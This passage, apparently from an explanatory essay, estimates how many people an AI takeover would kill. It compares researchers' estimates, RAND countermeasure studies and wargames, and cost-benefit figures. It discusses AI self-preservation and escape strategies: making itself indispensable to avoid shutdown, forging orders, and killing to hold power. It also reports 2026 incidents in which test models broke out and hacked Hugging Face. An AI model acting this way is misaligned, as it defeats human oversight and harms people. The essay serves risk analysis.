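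In a takeover, governments might be unable to organise anything on this scale. Rationing depends on people believing official orders, and an AI that could forge messages, as U3 does in Clymer's story, could make them doubt every instruction. The AI could also frighten exporters into closing their borders or send the remaining diesel to the wrong places. Rationing could also fail if the AI disrupted communications just to keep armies from coordinating.

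As in a nuclear winter, the AI might instead offer to organise the food supply in return for surrender. People in cities would be under the most pressure to accept. People in regions where farmers use few industrial inputs could hold out longer if they didn't rely on imported grain.

An AI that had won could also start feeding people, but it would have to work with whatever farmers had planted. If fighting had kept them out of their fields in spring, restoring power in July would help move and store food, but it wouldn't replace the crops they hadn't planted.

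## Could failed takeovers and human countermeasures also kill large numbers?

A failed AI takeover could still kill many people. If an AI releases a pathogen and engineers delete the AI the next day, the epidemic continues. Deleting the AI could even raise the death toll if only the AI knew how to make the cure. People might also do great harm to themselves by cutting off the power and networks that the AI runs on.

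Estimates of takeover deaths leave out some deaths from failed takeovers. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt includes failed attempts "along the path to takeover", but his figures assume that some AI eventually succeeds. If a failed attempt killed 20 million people and humans then stayed in control for good, his estimate wouldn't include those deaths.

### Why would an AI try something that will probably fail?

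An AI that expects its developers to delete or retrain it has little to lose by attacking. If waiting gives it a 1% chance of achieving its goals and attacking gives it 3%, attacking is the better choice even though it will probably fail. If it can't do much else, it might start an epidemic just to distract the people hunting for it.

The number of rogue AIs matters too, because it only takes one to start an epidemic. Suppose each has a 2% chance of being in a position where mass death would help it. With 50 of them, the chance that at least one is in that position is

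1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

This treats the AIs as independent. Fifty copies of the same model would probably reason alike, so they would add less risk than fifty different systems.

In informal discussions of takeover, people have pictured a failed attempt as something like a major industrial accident that kills millions. That would be far more deaths than any real industrial accident has caused. The collapse of the Banqiao Dam and dozens of others in China in August 1975 killed an estimated 26,000 to 240,000 people, through the floods and the hunger and disease that followed.

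"Millions" is only a guess, and the toll could be lower or much higher. An AI that fails probably lacked some ability it needed, so its pathogen might spread poorly or its cyberattack might last only a day. But the pandemic in the earlier worked example would kill about 276 million people whether or not the AI that started it took over.

Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover. A stockpile of good masks, for example, could save millions of people from a failed attack, though a stronger AI might still take over ten years later.

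### Fighting back with blunt tools

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined three measures the United States could try, alone and at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world. He assumed that the AI threatened people on a huge scale and could survive without human maintainers. He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, but he didn't estimate how many people any of them would kill.

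The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses wreck electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take

150 million × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The pulses might also do more damage to people than to the AI. Long wires pick up more of the energy than short ones, so power grids are vulnerable, while the walls of a large data centre would shield many of the computers inside. Losing the grid could still deprive the AI of electricity, but Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover while people had lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. In the food delivery model described earlier, a pulse that damaged the American grid for a year could cause a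 famine.

The countermeasure would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If they fired back, hundreds of millions of people could die before the AI had killed anyone.

Shutting down the internet seems gentler, but the internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where companies' networks connect, and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, so people would still have to find and delete every copy without the internet.

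Meanwhile they would lose much of what the internet supports, including payments, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer expects severe economic damage and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on what failed and for how long. Deaths during blackouts are the closest evidence on how many might die, but they probably overstate the toll of a short internet shutdown, because a water pump with electricity can run without the internet if somebody knows how to operate it by hand.

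Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, either to hunt down the rogue AI or to compete with it for computing power. This would do the least damage to infrastructure, and he thinks it is more likely to work, though he calls it highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. These would hurt far fewer people, but they work only if the AI hasn't spread and somebody knows where it is running.

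### When should people pull the plug?

Suppose an AI schedules 5% of a city's food deliveries. If the government switches it off, some shops run short for a few days. If five years later the AI schedules 80% of deliveries and the dispatchers who used to do the job have left, switching it off could leave the city hungry.

Evidence that an AI is dangerous may take years to build up, and switching it off by then could kill many more people than switching it off earlier would have. An AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to make itself indispensable, as the one in *AI 2027* does.

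A rough calculation shows how hard the choice could be. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1% of humanity and a takeover would kill half, as Greenblatt guesses. The shutdown saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than

1% ÷ 50% = 2 percentage points.

If officials think the chance of a takeover is 1%, even a shutdown that is certain to work would kill more people than it saves. If they think the chance is 20%, a shutdown that works one time in four would lower it by five percentage points and save more people than it kills. This comparison counts only deaths and leaves out the value of humanity staying in control, which many people would consider large.

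Officials might not know any of these numbers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which 50 people, including 17 current or former US government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that rogue AI agents were responsible and are still spreading.

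In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down the machines that seemed most at risk, but they doubted the government could do it. They also didn't know what wider effects their emergency measures would have. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

The players also had to decide whom to blame. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to contain it, and they couldn't do both. A wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers that nobody, including the AI, had planned, whereas in Clymer's story U3 has to forge evidence to start one.

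A shutdown can also come too late. In another exercise, held in Washington and based on *AI 2027*, the players had AI servers unplugged worldwide but still lost. It took them a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them fight it.

Players in the RAND exercises wanted machines with physical off-switches and infrastructure with backup systems. If manual backups let hospitals and water companies work for a few weeks without AI or the internet, a shutdown would kill fewer people, and officials could order one on weaker evidence.

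### The incidents of 2026

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover, but several have escaped from tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI had removed some of their usual safeguards to see what they could do.

There were no reports of injuries or deaths. The models obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said that its customers' data and services weren't affected. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered anything it hosts publicly. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real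 systems during testing.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training without access to the live internet reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). No injuries were reported. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. This delayed its research, but presumably no hospital or power grid depended on those models. Countermeasures usually do more harm when other people rely on the system.

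### Would a deadly failure lead to better safeguards?

Some people hope that a failed takeover would frighten governments into acting while they still could. If so, even a deadly failure might save lives in the long run. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this idea, but it also shows how easily people can miss a warning.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent communicating through a forbidden channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue. The models broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have reacted sooner, and calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

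Once the damage was public, OpenAI paused some training, expanded its monitoring and began rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the September incident, it moved frontier training offline. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the July disclosure.

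The wider industry changed less. Anthropic argued its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to pause, and neither company stopped developing new models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), Soares calls the breach a warning not to make AIs any smarter, while John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take them as signs that the models are powerful.

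A failure that killed people would be harder to dismiss, but a higher death toll doesn't guarantee a better response. In 2015, an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea. The country then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, which helped it respond to COVID-19 five years later. COVID-19 killed far more people, but it didn't lead to the massive investment in defences that Yudkowsky had in mind. The problem South Korea fixed after MERS had a known cause and a fairly cheap solution that the government could adopt by itself.

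A failed takeover might not have any of these. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they might argue for years about whether an AI had engineered an epidemic. If an AI attacked infrastructure during a crisis with China, many people would blame China. A severe epidemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept improving it.

The obvious response might be to use more AI. After the July breach, OpenAI argued that security teams need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. That may well be true, but relying on AI for defence would make AI harder to switch off.

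There also might not be a single shocking event. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they propose tracking it with warning levels from 0 to 5. Measurable harm first appears at level 4, and corrective measures no longer work at level 5. If they are right, governments that wait until people get hurt would have very little time left to act.

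Failures are probably most likely to lead to good safeguards if they clearly involve an AI, kill few people and leave governments able to respond. But the most dangerous AIs may never cause such a failure, because an AI that can wait until it is able to win has no reason to reveal itself earlier. Years without a deadly failure would therefore be only weak evidence that a takeover was unlikely.

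## Would the combined toll be near zero, near total or in between?

A takeover could bring war, disease, blackouts and hunger at the same time. Adding up a separate toll for each would count some people more than once, but the causes can also make each other worse, which raises the total. Few people have published guesses of the combined toll. Some of them think a takeover could well kill a quarter or half of humanity, while others expect it to kill either hardly anyone or almost everyone.

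### How Greenblatt gets to 50%

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes separate guesses about industrial expansion, AIs that want people dead, and the struggle for power, then combines the guesses.

The guess about industrial expansion has the most steps. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that a victorious AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or someone else might pay it to spare them, such as aliens it met later. (He includes acausal trade, a speculative idea in which parties that can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.) He gives a 20% chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing to expand. The chance that people are safe is then

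0.85 × 0.8 = 68%.

Some AIs might care a lot about people or not want to expand quickly, which raises his estimate of the chance that expansion does not kill a high fraction of humanity to around 75%. The remaining 25% includes a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone.

He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want people dead. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone anyway, he guesses that the struggle itself would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

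| Cause | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead | Not given (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |
| The struggle for power | 25% | 5% |
| All causes together | 50% | 25% |

A quarter of humanity is about two billion people. The 5% chance of extinction accounts for five of the 25 percentage points, so in the other 95% of cases the struggle kills an average of

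20% ÷ 0.95 ≈ 21%,

or 1.7 billion people. That is about six times the share killed in the Second World War, though it includes people killed after a partial victory.

Greenblatt doesn't derive the 25% from anything. He thinks the struggle could kill most people or almost nobody. In the comments under another copy of the Redwood Research post, he said that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. Both comparisons lower his estimate. The nuclear comparison is open to doubt, since in the most severe nuclear winter model 80% of people have no food after two years. Even a one-in-ten chance of that outcome would account for eight of his 25 percentage points.

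#### Do the parts add up?

To get the total, Greenblatt takes a 25% chance that everyone dies and assumes that about 35% of people die in the other cases:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but multiplying survival rates gives a similar result. Suppose the three causes are independent, and AIs that want people dead kill 6% on average. The share of people who survive all three is then

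0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 49%.

By the same method, about 66% of people (0.70 × 0.94) would survive if the struggle killed no one. By Greenblatt's numbers, the struggle therefore adds about 16% of humanity, or 1.35 billion people, to the long-run death toll. It would also kill another 700 million or so who would otherwise have died later, mostly from industrial expansion.

Greenblatt has said he imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, though he counts extinction if it comes within 300 years of the takeover. In the same comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that raised the average toll of expansion from 30% to 40%, the total would rise to about 58%, with no change in the guess for the struggle.

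### Other guesses

Before writing the notes, Greenblatt had guessed that deaths from a takeover might be spread around one billion. He was replying to someone who could imagine nearly everyone dying, or a failed takeover killing millions, but found a toll of around a billion suspiciously specific. Greenblatt was thinking of a huge war, mass killing to make an AI's control slightly more secure, or extreme environmental damage. Deaths from environmental damage would mostly count as deaths from industrial expansion.

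He described the spread as lognormal, so a toll three times smaller than a billion is about as likely as one three times larger. He didn't say how wide the spread was. If the toll had about a two-thirds chance of falling between 330 million and three billion, the average would be around 1.7 billion, because the rare enormous tolls raise it. So a typical toll of one billion is compatible with his later average of two billion.

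In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. Together these imply a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people, counting deaths from all causes. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he also put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50% than 99%. He warned that his probabilities have "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

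Greenblatt's own estimates have changed about as much. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover kills more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to 20%, and gave a 40% chance that it kills more than half. Under the revised estimates, at least 82 million people survive in half of the cases where most people die.

A researcher who gave figures much like Christiano's thought the similarity mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. That seems right. Several people may say "about half" only because none of them has a strong reason to say anything else.

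Larger groups haven't produced a more stable answer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, Tamay's question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years would reduce the population by at least 95%. The forecast was 68% when 226 people had answered and 30% when 309 had. The lower figure leaves a 70% chance of a toll between 10% and 95%. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate on this question, because nobody could reward them if everyone died.

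### Levin's case against a middling toll

In his reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects superintelligence to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. He gives four reasons to think a toll in between is unlikely.

The first is that people would fight back against industrial expansion. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive lead, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin thinks a middling toll would require an AI that cares enough about people to choose a gentler route to power, but not enough to mind killing billions of bystanders.

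That combination may be less unusual than it sounds. By the earlier calculation, an AI that valued human survival at between a billionth and a hundredth of the stakes would spare people when that meant giving up almost nothing, but would kill them to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. The upper end of that range is ten million times the lower end.

People can also stop fighting without dying. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The whole campaign killed several thousand Dutch people, still well under 0.1%. Surrender didn't protect everyone, though. The occupiers later murdered more than 100,000 of the country's Jews, for reasons that had nothing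 to do with Dutch resistance.

Levin's second argument is that defences hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep most patients alive during an epidemic until they run out of beds or drugs, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Power grids and supply chains behave similarly. Levin expects humans to either detect and defeat a hostile superintelligence early or lose all their protection at once.

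Blackouts provide some support for this, since hospitals may cope well until their diesel runs out. But it doesn't run out everywhere on the same day, and some people need it less than others. Suppose half of humanity lives in places where everything collapses and 80% of people die, and the other half lives in places that get by and lose 5%. The total is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%,

or about 3.5 billion people. Every place in this example has either a very high toll or a low one, and the world as a whole still has a middling toll.

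The same problem affects his third argument, which compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, Levin says, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a small range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers. But the passengers all hit the ground together, whereas a takeover would reach Lagos, Chicago and a village in the Andes in different ways and at different times.

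Levin adds that destructive power can grow quickly. Within a few decades of destroying Hiroshima, humans were able to destroy tens of thousands of city centres. An AI whose abilities grew exponentially might soon be able to kill humanity many times over, so it would spend little time at a level where it could kill only half. This makes it more likely that an AI could kill everyone, but not that it would want to, because a more powerful AI also gains less by killing.

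Finally, he argues that AIs may not be calm, calculating agents. He says that when current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. A superintelligence might make a discovery in physics that upset its understanding of the world, and turn on humanity even if doing so greatly harmed itself. If so, most of the deaths would happen because the AI wanted to exterminate people, and wouldn't count as takeover deaths.

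#### Where the 89% comes from

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He puts expected fatalities given a takeover at around 89%.

Those figures don't give 89% if all of the outcomes are takeovers. If the middle group loses half of humanity on average, expected fatalities are

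0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50% = 33%.

To get 89%, one has to leave out the 63% entirely and divide by what remains:

33% ÷ (29% + 8%) ≈ 89%.

Many of the outcomes in the 63% surely aren't takeovers, because they include AI that is well aligned or that people keep under control. But the calculation treats none of them as takeovers. An AI that seized all power and killed fewer than 82 million people would not count, so the high death toll is partly built into the definition. The average drops quickly if some of the 63 percentage points are takeovers with few deaths:

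| Percentage points that are takeovers with under 1% dead | Average share killed, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 30 | 49% |
| 63 | 33% |

If about half of them were, Levin's average would match Greenblatt's. So the two could agree about nearly every outcome and still report very different numbers.

Some people consider a bloodless takeover plausible. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey from December 2025, asked about the effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. The median probability was 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life. Only 12 people answered the first question and fewer answered the second, and disempowerment could be gradual, so these answers justify little more than giving the possibility some weight.

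Middling tolls aren't negligible in Levin's numbers either. They make up 8 of the 37 points that he treats as takeovers, or 22%.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors

Yudkowsky and Soares say the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't express complete certainty, but they think survival is so unlikely that the possibility shouldn't distract from the warning. Most of their case is about what an AI does after it has won. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would use the living world as fuel and take the Sun's energy, leaving the Earth to freeze.

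Soares has another argument that applies to the struggle. People might build a rival AI, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring all of humanity forever or building everything to withstand whatever AI people made next. Nearly all of humanity could die this way even if the AI had no use for the Earth's resources. These would be takeover deaths, because the AI would be killing to keep its power.

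One commenter replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using few resources compared with those needed to feed that human. An AI that already has a large robot economy could do this, but one that had just won a war and was short of robots couldn't. It could still destroy the few factories that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them would take people years and would be hard to hide.

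A reader of Greenblatt's post argued, much as Soares had, that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so releasing a killer virus as soon as it had enough robots would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, when the AI could simply keep building up its power. By the time it has enough robots to do without people, as in *AI 2027*, their deaths might hardly affect its chances of success.

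He also asked whether killing 90% of people would help an AI more than killing 30%. If the danger to the AI comes from governments, armies and AI companies, most of the benefit might come from killing the first 30%. But if anyone who could hide a few computers and train a rival AI is a danger, it might not be safe until almost nobody was left.

#### Would an AI care in the right way?

In Greenblatt's account, people survive mostly because AIs care about them slightly or expect something in return for keeping them alive. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slight caring probably wouldn't leave people alive and well, because an AI's other preferences would distort it. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans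 might want to edit them too. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways caring could go wrong, not as predictions.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he wouldn't count people as surviving if the AI replaced them with an improved imitation. Greenblatt defines death similarly but considers such a replacement less likely, because he thinks an AI that cares about people would fairly naturally respect what they want.

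Another commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether a slight preference would lead an AI to give up anything. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and an AI could prefer an Earth with people to one without but still prefer the galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to give up that share. He later put the chance that an AI cares this much for its own reasons at about 35%, and he relies more on trade.

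The total depends heavily on this. One reader of the Redwood Research notes gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any of these reasons to keep people alive. If the chance is 15% and expansion otherwise kills everyone, the share of people who survive falls to at most

0.15 × 0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 11%.

About nine in ten people die in this version, compared with half in Greenblatt's, although both use his guess that the struggle kills a quarter. So people who disagree widely about the combined toll may still agree about how many die in the struggle.

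### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined this question in 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for one that would prove them wrong. They considered nuclear war, disease and global warming, as he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

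Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. Burning cities would put less material into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland.

The team considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might be almost 100% lethal. An AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

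A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could also make the whole planet too hot for people. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. An AI would have to produce the stronger gases, or get humans to produce them, without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

Vermeer says none of these outcomes could happen by accident, because the AI would have to want extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, deceive people for long enough, and keep itself running after society collapsed. This is some reason to think the struggle alone would leave survivors, since an AI that only wanted power could stop once nobody threatened it. But if it shared Soares's worry about rivals, it might hunt down the survivors.

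The study is much less informative about tolls short of extinction. A plague that killed about 8.2 billion people and left 800,000 alive would count as a failure to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that an AI that had taken control could kill people by any method, not just the three considered, and over any length of time.

RAND's report recognised that methods could be combined. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report noted that a pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes hit the places where people had survived. It also warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

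### When one cause makes another worse

Take an invented epidemic that would kill 20% of people and an invented famine that would kill 30%. If the two have nothing to do with each other, 80% of people survive the epidemic and 70% of those survive the famine:

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

The other 44% die, which is less than the 50% you would get by adding the two tolls. The total would be lower still if the epidemic and the famine killed mostly the same people, such as the old and the sick. In the extreme case, everyone killed by the epidemic would otherwise have starved, and the total would be 30%.

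The two are unlikely to be unrelated, though. Hungry people are more likely to die of an infection, and sick farmers harvest less food. Suppose every percentage point on one toll adds half a point to the other:

epidemic toll = 20% + 0.5 × famine toll

famine toll = 30% + 0.5 × epidemic toll

Both equations hold when the epidemic kills about 47% of those exposed to it and the famine about 53%. The share who survive both is

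0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 25%,

so 75% of people die. The epidemic and the famine are the same as before, but the connection between them has killed another 31% of the population.

| Points that each toll adds to the other, per point | Total share killed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 97% |

The last two rows look much like the sudden collapse Levin expects, because a fairly small change in the connection raises the toll from three-quarters to nearly everyone. This happens only when the individual disasters are large. If the epidemic and the famine would each kill only 5% by themselves, a connection of 0.5 raises the total from just under 10% to 19%.

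Other effects would reduce the toll. If half the population dies and the grain stores survive, there is twice as much grain for each person left. An epidemic slows when frightened people stay at home. The equations ignore both effects, so they probably overstate the highest tolls. But a power station needs a minimum number of staff however few customers it has, so electricity might not become easier to supply as people died.

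An AI could deliberately strengthen or weaken these connections. If it gave farmers and power workers a cure first, a deadly epidemic might cause little hunger. If it attacked food deliveries during the epidemic, many people who recovered from the disease would starve.

### Which tolls are common in history?

The disasters described earlier give a rough test of whether middling tolls are rare:

| Disaster | Share of the affected population killed |
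|---|---|
| COVID-19, worldwide | 0.3% |
| 1918 influenza, worldwide | 1–5.6% |
| Second World War, worldwide | 3–3.7% |
| Refugee camps at Goma, in one month of 1994 | 6–10% |
| Second World War, Soviet Union | 14% |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 20–33% |
| Black Death, Europe | 25–50% |

All but the first would fall in Levin's middle group if they happened to the whole world. That counts against the idea that only a narrow set of conditions could kill a moderate share of people. But the list leaves out the many crises that killed hardly anyone, including most coups, so it can't show that middling tolls are more common than very low ones.

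Coups may be a poor guide to what an AI would do because, as commenters on Greenblatt's post pointed out, people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule. A massacre can also bring sanctions, which an AI that didn't need trade could ignore. Greenblatt replied that some governments get most of their money from minerals and need few of their citizens, and that indiscriminate killing still does little to help a coup succeed.

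The worst disasters in the table also lacked an opponent who could finish off the survivors. Plague and smallpox spread without anyone directing them, and Nazi Germany lost the war. The native people of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Spain founded its first lasting American colony, did face such an opponent. In 1514 the Spanish counted about 26,000 of them, already far fewer than before the conquest. By the late 1540s, a Spanish chronicler doubted that even 500 were left. Their society was gone, though some had children with the newcomers, and their descendants live on the island today.

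The colonists wanted the native people alive as workers and did not set out to exterminate them. When too few remained, the colonists brought in enslaved Africans. Most of the deaths came from forced labour, hunger, violence and disease, over about fifty years. Conquest can therefore kill nearly everyone as a side effect when the defeated have nowhere to go and nobody comes to help. All of humanity could be in that position after an AI takeover.

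## How much does the size of the toll change the case for acting now?

Many people who work on AI risk care mainly about the long-term future, which a takeover could ruin even if it killed nobody. The toll matters much more to someone who counts only people alive today, and only whether they die. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, and the struggle would kill a quarter of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses. The expected number of deaths is

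0.10 × 0.25 × 8.2 billion = 205 million.

If the struggle would kill 1% of people, the expected number is 8.2 million, about seven weeks' worth of the world's deaths from all causes. The earlier figure is more than three years' worth. The 10% chance is only an illustration, and a different chance would change both figures in proportion.

This comparison exaggerates how much the struggle matters to the case for prevention. Preventing a takeover would also prevent the deaths from industrial expansion and from AIs that want people dead. If Greenblatt's guesses about those deaths are right, a takeover kills about 51% of people if the struggle kills a quarter of them and about 35% if it kills 1%. The lower struggle toll reduces expected deaths from 415 million to 286 million, so most of the case for prevention remains. The struggle's toll matters far more to someone who expects a victorious AI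 to leave people alive.

### Putting a price on the risk

US government agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. That is the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. It is about 280 times the $50,000 per life that Stix and colleagues used.

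About 8.5 million of the 205 million expected deaths would be American, if Americans died at the same rate as everyone else. If avoiding one death is worth $14.2 million, avoiding all of these would be worth $121 trillion, or roughly four years of US economic output. With a 1% toll, the total would be $4.8 trillion. But no programme could remove the whole risk, so these figures are not estimates of how much to spend.

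Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out what a more modest reduction is worth. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves

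0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

on average. They value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. Then they assume that all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package still passes.

A struggle that killed a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, wouldn't count as a catastrophe under their definition. Their method works for smaller tolls too, though. The table applies it to a programme that lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.1 points, using the current $14.2 million, a population of 340 million and the same discounting:

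| Share of people a takeover would kill | American lives saved on average | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 306,000 | $2.2 trillion |
| 50% | 170,000 | $1.2 trillion |
| 25% | 85,000 | $610 billion |
| 1% | 3,400 | $25 billion |

Counting only people alive now reduces the benefit by about a fifth, because some of it would go to Americans born during the decade.

The discount rate matters little by comparison. Using 2% instead of 7% would raise every value by about 60%, while the share of people killed can change the result 90-fold. So can the effect of the programme, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better guess, but the effect could also be much less than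 0.1.

Of the roughly $320 billion itemised in the package, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. If that $10 billion lowered the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth spending even at a 1% toll. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, the benefit would be worth $61 billion at a 25% toll but only $2.5 billion at a 1% toll, which is less than the amount spent.

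#### A much larger recommendation, and a much smaller one

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country produces per person in a year. At the same value per life, if a takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would kill a quarter of people, each person's risk of death is 2.5%, and avoiding it is worth $250,000. If the takeover would kill 1% of people, the risk is 0.1%, and avoiding it is worth $10,000.

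Jones then builds a model that accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In this model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade if the risk is 1%, and nothing if it is 0.1%.

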